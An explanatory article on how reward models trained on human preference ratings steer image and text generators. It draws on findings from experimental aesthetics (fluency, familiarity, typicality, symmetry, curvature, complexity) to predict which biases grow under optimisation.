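# Which human aesthetic biases grow when AI generators are trained to please

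## How predicted ratings steer image and text generators

Developers often tune image and text generators to raise a score that predicts how much people will like the output. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the images to raise such a score. Across 5,000 images, a separate classifier's average estimate of the faces' attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

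The predicted rating also went up, so the pictures had improved by that measure. The rating came from a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an output. Reward models learn from preference data, which are records of people rating outputs or choosing between them. The predicted rating can therefore reflect anything people tend to like, including things nobody meant to ask them about.

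### Experimental aesthetics

Psychologists have studied such likings since the nineteenth century. Their field, experimental aesthetics, measures what people find beautiful or likeable, and why. Its founder, Gustav Theodor Fechner, set out the approach in his 1876 book *Vorschule der Ästhetik*. He called it aesthetics "from below" because it starts from people's judgements of particular objects rather than from a philosophical definition of beauty.

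*The golden ratio* recounts Fechner's best-known experiment, in which he made ten rectangles of different proportions and asked many observers to pick the best and the worst. The favourite had a width-to-length ratio of about 0.62, close to the golden ratio. The result has not held up well. A much later study, *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness*, found a slight preference for the golden ratio in photographs of people but no significant one in geometric shapes. It also suggests that earlier studies disagreed because the golden ratio can be the average of everyone's choices without being the most frequent choice. The same problem can arise whenever a single number represents many people's taste.

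Researchers in the field still use Fechner's basic methods. They ask people to rate items, choose between two, or rank several, and they vary one property of the items to see whether the answers change. They report, among other things, that people tend to like things that are familiar, typical or good-looking, and things with high processing fluency, meaning that the mind takes them in easily. A person who picks the better of two AI images does much the same task as Fechner's observers, but developers collect hundreds of thousands of these answers and train a model on them.

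### From choices to a score

The usual procedure is to show a rater two outputs for the same prompt and record which one the rater chooses. A neural network then learns to assign scores that reproduce the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. If outputs A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

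P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a difference of 1, A has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 2 would raise that chance to 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%.

During training, each recorded choice has a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Choosing B changes the scores more because the model gave it a lower probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

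Since only the difference between scores counts, adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. A score therefore means little by itself, and different models don't share a common scale. For a single AI-made portrait, Mannering and colleagues report scores of 0.79, 20.52, 0.30 and 9.23 from four reward models.

The formula also gives the same result whether raters disagree with one another or each rater is inconsistent. A score difference of 1 fits the data equally well if every rater picks A about 73% of the time or if about 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both cases A has the higher score, and a generator trained hard enough to maximize the score will produce A for everybody.

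### The reward models in common use

Six image reward models appear repeatedly in the research. Most are built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, or on a similar network.

- The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates the answer to "How much do you like this image", from 1 to 10. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, lists its training data as ratings of 176,000 AI-made images and 15,000 logos, plus a collection of 250,000 photographs from a photo-contest site. It fits ratings directly, without Bradley–Terry, and ignores the prompt.
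- PickScore learned from 583,747 examples by users of a web app, as Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, describe. Users wrote their own prompts, saw two images and clicked the one they personally preferred, or declared a tie.
- ImageReward rests on 136,892 compared pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had hired annotators score each image for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and only then rank the images by preference.
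- MPS uses 918,315 pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked for separate judgements of aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Their definition of aesthetics included composition, colour matching, clarity and atmosphere.
- HPSv2.1 is a 2024 update of a model whose original data held about 798,000 comparisons. Its developers say on the project page of *HPS v2* that they trained the update on "higher quality datasets". For the original data, according to Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, annotators ranked images on quality and match with the prompt, and quality took precedence.
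- HPSv3 learned from 1.17 million comparisons. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, asked annotators to weigh aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence, and added choices that users of the image service Midjourney had made for themselves.
- Reward models for text score a written response to a prompt. Bradley–Terry is common practice here too, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note. Raters mark one of two responses as the better one, so a liking for a certain kind of prose reaches the score mixed with opinions about whether the answer is right or useful.

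These models differ widely in how accurately they predict people's choices. Kirstain and colleagues tested several on choices they had not used to train PickScore. PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which matched random guessing under their scoring of ties. The experts did not know what users had in mind when writing their prompts, so PickScore's lead over them is less impressive than it sounds.

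Raters also often disagree. In the data of Xu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Ma and colleagues report higher agreement, an average of 76.5%, but their annotators first had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Of the pairs these annotators judged, the training set kept only those with more than 95% confidence in the verdict. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that this discards disagreement, where unconventional taste would show up. The objection seems fair, because such a filter doesn't distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual preferences.

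The developers' own taste also affects the predictors. Schuhmann kept a simple linear version of the LAION predictor because its rankings looked best in the team's "subjective view", although some other versions had slightly lower prediction errors. One model's ratings can also influence the next model. To find high-quality photographs for HPSv3's data, Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor over images from the internet and kept the top 10% in each category, 57,759 images in all.

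### Four ways to use a score

A developer can apply a score before, during or after training a generator. These methods differ in optimisation pressure, which is how far they push the generator towards higher predicted ratings.

The earliest step is filtering, in which the developer scores a large pool of images and trains the generator only on those above some threshold. Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million, roughly a quarter, scored at least 5, and the makers of Stable Diffusion v1 trained on that subset. Only 625,000 scored at least 6.5. It is hard to establish how much such filters have shaped today's generators. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data; the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic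 data and "filtered publicly available data".

In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n outputs for a prompt, and the user or the service keeps the one with the highest score. The generator itself is unchanged. Xu and colleagues picked one image out of 64 this way. The method works, at least at moderate selection pressure. Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred PickScore's selections to the generator's ordinary output, with a win rate of 71.4%. The candidates in that test came from different random starting points and from reworded prompts, with additions such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning". Selection has a limited effect because it can only choose among things the generator already produces.

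Noise optimisation searches more actively. Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture, so a different starting noise gives a different picture. The method ReNO, which Mannering and colleagues used on the unattractive faces, improves one image's score by adjusting this noise in small steps, with the generator itself unchanged. Abdel Magid and colleagues write the step as

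ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η ∇[K(ε_t) + λR(G(ε_t, p), p)]

Here ε is the noise, p the prompt, G the generator and R the reward model. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the noise that raises the bracketed expression fastest, η sets the size of the step, and λ sets the weight of the reward. K is a regularisation term that restrains the search. The faces in the opening example went through 20 such steps with HPSv2.1 as R. The procedure has no explicit term for attractiveness. R takes the prompt into account, but a prettier face can raise the reward by more than a poorer match with the prompt lowers it.

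Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so it affects every later output. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo and colleagues studied two image generators tuned this way: DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned on HPSv2.1 and a measure of how well the image matches the prompt, and a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore. Developers often add a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the tuned generator close to its base model, the generator before any training on preferences.

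Alternatively, because a reward model is a neural network, a developer can use its gradients directly to calculate how each weight in an image generator would have to change for the score to rise. Xu and colleagues did this with a method called ReFL. Their generator removed noise in 40 steps, and ImageReward could reliably tell good images from bad ones only after about step 30. They therefore computed the gradient at a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40, because using the last step alone made training very unstable. They also mixed in the generator's original training objective to slow overfitting.

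A generator can pick up raters' preferences even without a reward model, because some methods tune it directly on the raters' recorded choices. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one such method, direct preference optimisation, to tune the generator SDXL on the Pick-a-Pic data. It found biases on several detailed visual dimensions in both the choices and the tuned generator's images.

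Filtering, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can also steer text generators. Noise optimisation as described above needs a generator that starts from continuous noise, so it applies mainly to image generators.

### Amplification and inherited bias

Amplification means that the reward makes a trait more common or more extreme in the tuned model's outputs than in the base model's. Suppose 80% of a base model's portraits show people smiling. If the share rises to 95% after tuning because smiling faces score higher, the extra 15 percentage points are amplification. If it stays at 80%, the tuned model has only inherited the base model's bias towards smiles.

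Mannering and colleagues found both bias already present in a generator and bias added by optimisation. Given a prompt for an unattractive face, SDXL-Turbo produced images with an average attractiveness of 0.49 before noise optimisation and 0.69 after it. PixArt-α reached 0.87 after optimisation with the same prompt, but it had followed the prompt much better at the start. Nearly all of the attractiveness in its final images therefore came from optimisation, whereas most of SDXL-Turbo's was there already. The final scores alone don't separate these two sources of bias. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the classifier learned attractiveness from labelled photographs of celebrities and its scores cannot go above 1.

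Measuring how much a bias grows requires a starting model that predicted ratings haven't already shaped, and one may not exist. Guo and colleagues compared DanceFlux with FLUX Dev, but they think FLUX Dev had probably already gone through some aesthetic tuning. If so, the comparison measures only the latest round, and bias that grew in earlier rounds looks inherited. Filtering causes the same problem, because a generator trained on high-scoring pictures reflects the predictor's preferences before tuning begins.

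The "because" in the definition is a causal claim that needs separate evidence. Repeatedly changing an image's noise may alter the picture whatever the reward is. To check for this, Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the same optimisation with a target that rewarded fine, high-frequency detail and had learned nothing from human data. If a trait grows as much under that target as under PickScore, its growth is not evidence of human taste.

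## Drawing up a list of suspect preferences from laboratory studies

The case that human taste caused a trait to grow is stronger if someone predicted the growth beforehand. A tuned generator will differ from its base model in dozens of ways, and most of these differences are easy to explain psychologically afterwards. Researchers can use laboratory studies of taste to name the likely traits in advance.

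An auditor can often reuse materials from laboratory studies. If a psychologist has shown people a curved and an angular drawing of the same lamp, the auditor can give both drawings to a reward model and compare the scores. This is a matched-pair test, in which the two versions differ in one trait. A useful prediction includes the direction of the difference and, ideally, some circumstances in which the human preference disappears or reverses. A reward model that rewards symmetry even where people dislike it has learned a cruder preference than the human one.

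### How ease becomes liking

One theory covers many of the relevant findings. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, propose that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. By liking, they mean immediate pleasure in looking or listening, not a judgement of artistic value. Their proposal has four parts.

Objects differ in how easily the mind takes them in, which psychologists usually measure by how fast people recognise them. Symmetry and strong contrast with the background speed up recognition, and so can things outside the object. In a 1998 experiment, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday things such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, they flashed a faint contour, too briefly for anyone to notice, which either matched the picture or didn't. People recognised pictures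 faster after a matching contour, and a separate group liked those pictures more. The pictures themselves had not changed, so their features can't explain the difference.

The second part is that ease feels good. Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded activity in people's facial muscles as they looked at easy and difficult pictures. The easy pictures produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling, within three seconds and well before people gave a rating. The frowning muscle showed no difference. It is less certain why ease feels good. Ease may be a sign that recognition is going well, or that the thing is familiar and therefore probably harmless.

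Third, people attribute the feeling to the object. Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested this by playing background music while people rated pictures, some of which followed a related word. Participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still liked the pictures that followed related words more. Those who were told that it might affect their feelings showed no such preference. People seem to base their ratings on the pleasant feeling until they have another explanation for it.

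The last part concerns expectations. Ease has a particularly strong effect when it is unexpected and its source isn't obvious. People discount it when they notice an irrelevant cause, such as an experimenter repeatedly showing them the same thing.

A reward model has no such feelings and no record of how quickly a rater recognised anything. It can learn an effect of fluency only through properties of the output that made processing easier for many raters. Contours flashed in a laboratory don't affect preference data, but prompts might. In another experiment by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, people liked a picture most when the preceding word named it ("dog", then a dog), less when the word was merely associated with it ("key", then a lock), and least when the two were unrelated. People who rate AI images have often just read a prompt. If the same effect operates there, they will like the picture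 they expect from the prompt somewhat more than an unusual one that is equally faithful to it. This extrapolates from simple pictures of objects, and testing it would require pairs of images that are equally faithful to the prompt.

Fluency also matters for text, where it affects belief as well as liking. Reber and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe a statement when it rhymed or contrasted strongly with its background. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024), in which one of the theory's original authors helps to revise it, adds that people prefer names that are easy to pronounce. Easily read prose could therefore score higher with a text reward model both because it seems nicer and because it seems more correct.

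### Repeated exposure

The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that repeated exposure alone makes people like a neutral thing more. Later researchers found this mere exposure effect with faces, words, melodies and other things. Fluency may explain the effect, since people process familiar items faster than new ones.

Liking doesn't keep rising indefinitely with repeated exposure. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana in which liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was inconspicuous and fallen if it was obvious. A later meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles also found that liking for visual items generally rose and then declined.

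Cutting (2003) tested the effect with Impressionist paintings. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) recounts that he briefly showed psychology undergraduates both famous and lesser-known works, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. Afterwards, these students chose the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen them. Across his studies, adults tended to prefer paintings whose images were more common, but children did not, which fits the idea that adults had acquired the preference through years of seeing the famous ones. Cutting concluded that exposure helps to maintain the artistic canon.

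Meskin and colleagues suspected that quality also plays a part. They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics deride as kitsch. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after the exposure. Accounts of the Millais result differ. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, a press statement, reports that people liked his paintings more, and Big Think reports little or no change. In their own summary, the researchers claim only that people didn't like his paintings less. Because the study compared only two painters, a difference other than quality could also explain the contrast.

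The researchers suggest using repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad, but this evidence doesn't justify that. When choosing pictures for a follow-up, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, then dropped him because they had come to like his work. Selecting material that way removes the cases most likely to contradict the hypothesis.

Participants at first liked Kinkade's paintings slightly more than Millais's, a detail Big Think mentions in passing but which may matter more for a reward model. Preference data mostly record reactions to a first viewing, so a rater will still choose a picture that they would tire of by the tenth.

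Widely reproduced subjects and styles are predicted to score higher than obscure ones of similar quality. Cutting's famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings would be convenient for a first test. However, CLIP and similar networks were probably also trained on more copies of the famous paintings, so a higher score might come from that training and have little to do with raters. The score is not expected to reflect the decline with repeated viewing, because it depends on the picture and perhaps the prompt, and both are the same on the hundredth viewing.

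### Typicality and averageness

People tend to prefer typical members of a category. Reber and colleagues list studies that found this for colour patches, paintings and furniture, but the best-known work is on faces. Langlois and Roggman argued in 1990 that attractive faces lie close to the mathematical average of the population. Experimenters usually make average faces by blending photographs of several people.

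One evolutionary explanation is that an average face might indicate health, so people who found such faces attractive would have chosen better mates. But Kalick and colleagues found no relation between how typical a face is and health. Mate choice also doesn't explain why people prefer typical dogs, birds and watches, as Halberstadt and Rhodes (2000) reported. In later unpublished work on unpleasant objects, Halberstadt found that people considered typical guns more attractive than unusual ones.

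Fazendeiro and Winkielman tested the fluency explanation with patterns that participants couldn't already have a taste for. Participants studied several random-looking arrangements of dots, all distortions of one prototype they didn't see. In a later test, they preferred the prototype to other new patterns, wrongly remembered having seen it, and showed more activity in the smiling muscle when they looked at it. This is good evidence that people can acquire a preference for the typical from a few examples. Reber and colleagues described the work when it was still an unpublished manuscript, and their review gives the direction of such results but not their size.

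Typicality also depends on the category people have in mind. Yoo and colleagues describe experiments with androgynous faces, which are typical as human faces but not as male or female ones. Participants processed these faces easily and liked them when they only had to detect whether a face was present, but found them difficult to process and disliked them when they had to sort faces into male and female.

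A reward model trained on choices like these should give higher scores to typical examples of whatever the prompt names. For the prompt "a bird", a picture of a songbird should score higher than an equally well-made picture of a pelican. An androgynous portrait should score higher for "a person" than for "a woman", although the lower score for "a woman" could also reflect a poorer match with the prompt. Blended images are poor test material unless the tester controls for smoothness, because blending also blurs skin and other textures.

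The preference for typical examples has two known limits. Smith and Melara found that musical novices preferred typical chord progressions while experts did not, so the preference in a dataset should depend on who rated it. And some exaggerated features, such as fuller lips, can make a face more attractive than the average one.

### Symmetry

People generally prefer symmetrical shapes. The fluency theory's explanation is that one half of a symmetrical figure predicts the other, so there is less to take in. In 1991 Palmer tested ease separately from the amount of information by showing people the same dot patterns in different orientations. They rated patterns with mirror symmetry highest when the axis was vertical, which is the symmetry people detect fastest, lower when it was horizontal and lowest when it was diagonal. The ratings were of how "good" a figure looked, which isn't quite the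 same as how much people liked it.

The preference for symmetry varies with the subject of the picture. Bertamini, Rampone and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes*, made perfectly symmetrical versions of 60 greyscale images and asked 42 students to rate beauty. Each student saw only one version of any image. Perfect symmetry raised beauty ratings for abstract shapes by about 0.28 standard deviations of a student's ratings, and for faces by about 0.09. It lowered ratings for landscapes by about 0.17 and made no significant difference for flowers.

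A mirrored landscape probably looks artificial because hills and trees don't come in matching halves. Symmetry makes the picture easier to process, but it also makes the landscape less typical. The gain for faces is small, and it is slightly doubtful because the researchers made the symmetrical faces by blending the left and right sides, which may also have evened out the skin. Students were also not very consistent, and those who liked symmetry in faces were no more likely than others to like it in flowers.

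It isn't clear that people find symmetry pleasant when they are not asked to judge it. Pecchinenda, Bertamini and colleagues (2014), in *The Pleasantness of Visual Symmetry*, flashed a symmetrical or random dot pattern for 150 milliseconds and then showed a word, which participants had to classify as positive or negative. If symmetry feels good, it should speed up responses to positive words. The first 20 participants were no faster, though they classified positive words slightly more accurately after a symmetrical pattern (98% against 95%). Another 20 people, who also had to report whether each pattern was symmetrical, responded to positive words 72 milliseconds faster after a symmetrical pattern. The researchers concluded from all four of their experiments that symmetry can produce a pleasant feeling spontaneously, but only when other effects of the task don't interfere. This conclusion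 is tentative because the samples were small.

If a reward model follows the human preferences that Bertamini and colleagues found, mirroring should raise the score of an abstract shape and perhaps a face, leave a flower's score about the same, and lower a landscape's. This would be easy to test because the researchers have made their images public. If mirroring also raises the score of landscapes, the model is probably responding to regularity itself.

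### Curved contours

The preference for curved over angular shapes is the best measured on the list. *How Universal Is Preference for Visual Curvature?* (Chuquichambi, Vartanian and colleagues, 2022) combined 309 effect sizes from 61 studies with 11,023 participants. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Hedges' g is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a correction for small samples. If ratings are normally distributed, a g of 0.39 means that a random rating of a curved item is higher than a random rating of an angular one about 61% of the time.

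The average hides large differences between studies:

| Condition | Effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Limited viewing time (up to 7 seconds) | 0.75 |
| Unlimited viewing time | 0.32 |
| Meaningless shapes | 0.56 |
| Objects | 0.42 |
| Logos, typefaces and similar designs | 0.30, not significant |
| Rooms and building façades | −0.04, not significant |
| People without relevant training | 0.41 |
| Experts in architecture, design and the arts | −0.03, not significant |

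The figure for experts comes from only 18 effect sizes. The researchers found no sign of publication bias, but the analysis omits 20 eligible studies because the necessary data were unavailable.

Psychologists have competing explanations for why people prefer curves. Some think that sharp angles suggest danger, though brain-imaging evidence for this is mixed. Another explanation is fluency, meaning that curves may be easier to process. *Explaining the curvature effect* (Clemente et al., 2023) cites a finding that people detect smooth contours faster than angular ones. Familiarity also plays a part. In *Shape familiarity modulates preference for curvature in drawings of common-use objects* (Chuquichambi, Palumbo et al., 2021), 49 students rated drawings of 45 objects, each in a curved and an angular version, and then chose the more familiar shape for each object. They preferred the curved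 versions overall, even when they found both shapes equally familiar. But the preference disappeared or reversed when the angular shape was more familiar, both in this experiment and in a second one that used forced choices.

Raters comparing two AI images can probably take as long as they need, so the effect for unlimited viewing time, 0.32, seems the better guide. It corresponds to a win rate of about 59% for the curved version. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that reproduced this preference exactly would score the curved version about 0.36 higher, before any rescaling of its scores. The conversion is rough because Hedges' g here reflects differences between people and between objects, and because the 2022 meta-analysis excluded studies in which people chose directly between a curved and an angular item, as raters do. Even so, a score difference of 2, equivalent to an 88%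 win rate, would be far more than human taste for curves can account for.

An auditor can also check the prediction's exceptions. The preference should be weak or absent for rooms, façades, and things people know to be angular.

### Contrast, clarity and colour

In their 1998 work, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz also showed people circles for one second each. People judged a circle prettier when it contrasted strongly with its background. A second group, asked how ugly the circles were, rated the high-contrast ones less ugly, so contrast hadn't simply made all judgements more extreme.

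Reber and Schwarz then varied the viewing time from 0.3 to 10 seconds. If people like contrast because it helps them see, the preference should disappear once they have had plenty of time to look, whereas a liking for contrast itself should remain. At 10 seconds contrast made no difference, as the fluency theory predicts.

This result gives weaker support than one might expect for the prediction that a reward model will favour crisp, high-contrast pictures. People who can look at a large image on a screen for as long as they like don't need extra contrast to make it out. If a model does favour such pictures, a likelier reason is that raters treat sharpness as a mark of quality, or that their instructions told them to. For instance, Zhang and colleagues included clarity in their definition of aesthetics. An auditor should therefore start with contrast changes too small to affect how well anyone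 can see the subject. If those changes still raised the score, legibility would be a less likely explanation.

The evidence on colour is thinner still. In a follow-up by Bertamini and colleagues, 25 people rated colour versions of images as more beautiful than greyscale ones. Bertamini and colleagues also describe Hůla and Flegr's study of 52 wildflowers, in which people preferred more colourful flowers, particularly blue ones. These results support a prediction that removing colour will lower the score. They don't establish that more saturation is always better, or that people who like blue flowers will also like blue food. In many cases, a preference for typicality would lead people to prefer a thing in its usual colour.

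### Complexity

Ease alone doesn't explain what people like, since they prefer paintings to blank pages. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, as Ball et al. explain, focused on arousal as the link between an object's properties and people's response to it. In his account, simple things are boring and very complex ones overwhelming, so liking should be highest somewhere in the middle, and a graph of liking against complexity should look like an inverted U.

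Reber and colleagues accept the curve but explain it differently, by how easily people process a pattern. When a pattern is very simple, people attribute the ease to its simplicity rather than to beauty. As complexity increases, the source of the ease becomes less obvious, which increases the pleasure. Beyond some point the pattern becomes hard to process, and liking falls. The explanation is reasonable, but it is difficult to refute because it allows a peak almost anywhere.

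Critics of Berlyne have questioned whether complexity is the right variable. Martindale, Moore and Borkum found in 1990 that a picture's meaningfulness predicted preference better than its complexity did. People can also find a complex shape easier to recognise than a simple one if its parts repeat or support each other. The level of complexity people like most also changes with experience, and people with art training tend to prefer more complex and less symmetrical designs than people without it.

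Testing complexity requires a series of images, because two points can't distinguish a steady rise or fall from one side of a peak. An auditor could take one scene and add detail in five or six steps, keeping the subject recognisable. If raters' taste follows Berlyne's curve and the model has learned it, the score should fall at the cluttered end. It might not fall if the training data contained few overloaded images, since the model would then have had little chance to learn where people's liking declines.

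### Prettiness and interest

The complexity findings point to a broader objection, that fluency theory explains why people find things pretty but not why they value strange or difficult art. People admire Picasso's *Guernica* even though it is hard to decipher. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, note that many studies link liking to ease of processing, while others link it to difficulty.

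They resolve this by splitting liking into pleasure and interest. Pleasure is a fast, automatic response that depends on how easy something is to process. Interest comes from deliberate effort, especially when something difficult starts to make sense. A study of first reactions will therefore mostly measure pleasure, while one that gives people time and a reason to think will measure more of the interest. Some of the evidence above fits this. The preference for curves is more than twice as large when viewing time is limited, and the preference for contrast disappears when people look for a long time.

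A different reply draws on predictive accounts of the mind, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. Yoo and colleagues describe two versions. In one, which they attribute to Brielmann and Dayan, the immediate reward from a picture depends on how probable the picture was under the viewer's internal model of the world. This version is close to the original fluency theory and favours expected pictures. In the other, pleasure comes when prediction error shrinks faster than the viewer expected. A picture that is puzzling at first can be more enjoyable than one that was clear from the start, because there was more error to remove.

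Yoo and colleagues add that preferences depend on people's goals. Someone who wants a definite answer will value ease, while someone who wants to explore may value difficulty. In one experiment they cite, people put into an exploratory frame of mind preferred atypical patterns to typical ones, but a control group did not. Silvia and colleagues also found stable differences between people. Interest in abstract art was associated mainly with its novelty and complexity in the larger of two groups, and with feeling able to understand it in the smaller.

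The addition makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove, since almost any preference can be explained by a suitable goal. Testing it requires studies that set or measure the goal beforehand. Yoo and colleagues make one prediction that could be tested this way, which they describe as untested. They expect people to like ambiguous art when they are just thinking about it and dislike it when they have to reach a clear conclusion.

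Rating AI images is a task of the second sort. Raters have to decide quickly which of two pictures is better because many more are waiting. If the prediction is right, preference data will understate how much the same people would enjoy an ambiguous picture on their own wall. More careful instructions may not fix this. Wilson and colleagues found in 1993 that people who had to explain why they liked a poster chose posters they enjoyed less at home than people who didn't have to explain.

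Fluency can also lower a picture's ratings. In some recent studies that Yoo and colleagues cite, people rated a pattern from an unpleasant category lower when they could recognise it more easily. Researchers disagree about whether fluency always adds some pleasure or just strengthens whatever response the content produces. An auditor could compare clear and blurred versions of pleasant and unpleasant scenes. If fluency only strengthens the response, clarity should raise ratings of the pleasant scenes and lower ratings of the unpleasant ones.

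The table sets out the resulting list. The strength of evidence refers to the human preference, not to whether any reward model shares it.

| Preference | Strength of evidence | Does liking keep rising? | Expected trace in generated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar things | Strong for repeated exposure in general; mixed for art | Peaks, then declines with obvious repetition | Widely reproduced subjects and styles; no penalty for repeating them |
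| Typical examples | Strong in direction, across many categories | Highest near the typical example, with exceptions for some exaggerated features | The most ordinary version of what the prompt names; average-looking faces |
| Symmetry | Good for abstract shapes; weak for faces; reversed for landscapes | Depends on the subject | Balanced shapes and faces, but not mirrored scenery |
| Curved contours | Strong: g = 0.39 over 61 studies, but highly variable | Unclear, as most studies compare only two versions | Rounder objects; little change in rooms, buildings or things people know as angular |
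| Contrast and clarity | Good for brief viewing; absent at 10 seconds | Levels off once people can see easily | Sharp subjects that stand out from the background |
| Colour | Weak | Unknown | Colour in place of greyscale; perhaps usual colours for familiar things |
| Moderate complexity | Moderate; critics dispute the variable itself | Peaks, at a level that depends on experience | More detail up to a point, then a lower score for clutter |
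| Ambiguity and challenge | Moderate, and dependent on the viewer's goals | Varies between people | Fewer puzzling or unresolved images, because quick choices undervalue them |

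## Working out which preferences will grow under optimisation

A preference that psychologists measure in the laboratory may never show up in a tuned generator. A reward model averages the choices of many people, which removes tastes that differ from one person to the next. The developer then trains the generator to score higher, and the effect on a trait depends on whether liking keeps rising as the trait increases or peaks at some level. An auditor with rough estimates of how much people agree and how their liking changes with the trait can predict a good deal about which preferences will grow, using only a little algebra.

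### What survives averaging

If half of all raters like warm colours and the other half like cool colours equally strongly, warm pictures will win half of their comparisons with cool ones. The reward model will then learn no preference between them, even though every rater has one. Averaging keeps what psychologists call shared taste, the part of people's ratings on which they agree, but not private taste, the part peculiar to each person.

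Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured how much of taste is private and how much is shared. Ninety-five women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. The repeat was needed to separate private taste from inconsistency, because an unusually high rating should recur only if it reflects taste. Among the roughly half of the women who went by their own taste, private taste accounted for a variance of 1.34 in the ratings of paintings and shared taste for 0.46, so private taste made up 74% of taste in abstract paintings. For faces, the variances were 0.68 and 1.18, so private taste made up 36%.

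Averaging over k raters divides the private variance by k and leaves the shared variance unchanged. With ten raters, the private variance for paintings falls from 1.34 to 0.13. Shared taste was only a quarter of these women's taste in paintings, but it makes up more than three-quarters of the variance in the average, ignoring inconsistency. An average score can therefore seem reliable even when people hardly agree about the pictures.

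The surviving differences are also smaller for paintings. Their shared ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for faces, so there is more reward to gain from a better-looking face than from a better abstract painting. The ratio is approximate because the researchers chose pictures that varied widely, and asked about liking for paintings but attractiveness for faces.

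*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared more kinds of picture. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the agreement from that study's open data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Agreement was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for building exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. People were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement about art. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives lower figures for the same study, from 66% for faces to 8% for art, but in much the same order.

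The reason agreement differs is less clear. Vessel suggests, in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), that judgements of faces and landscapes are more likely to affect daily decisions, so people come to value similar features. Bruder and her co-authors tried to extend the idea to voices. They expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, less about pop singing and least about opera, but their 62 listeners agreed about opera roughly as much as about lullabies, and less about pop. Chamberlain adds that people may agree because they have had similar experiences, so a different group of raters could share a different taste. An auditor should therefore rely on measured agreement for the kind of picture being audited rather than a general rule about nature and culture.

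On these figures, preferences about faces and scenery should reach the score largely intact, while many preferences about artistic style should cancel.

### Disputed pictures

Averaging votes disadvantages some pictures more than others. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) describes the contest photographs that later became part of the LAION predictor's training data. The photographs received an average of 210 votes each, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among photographs with similar average scores, those with widely scattered votes tended to have unconventional subjects or techniques. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

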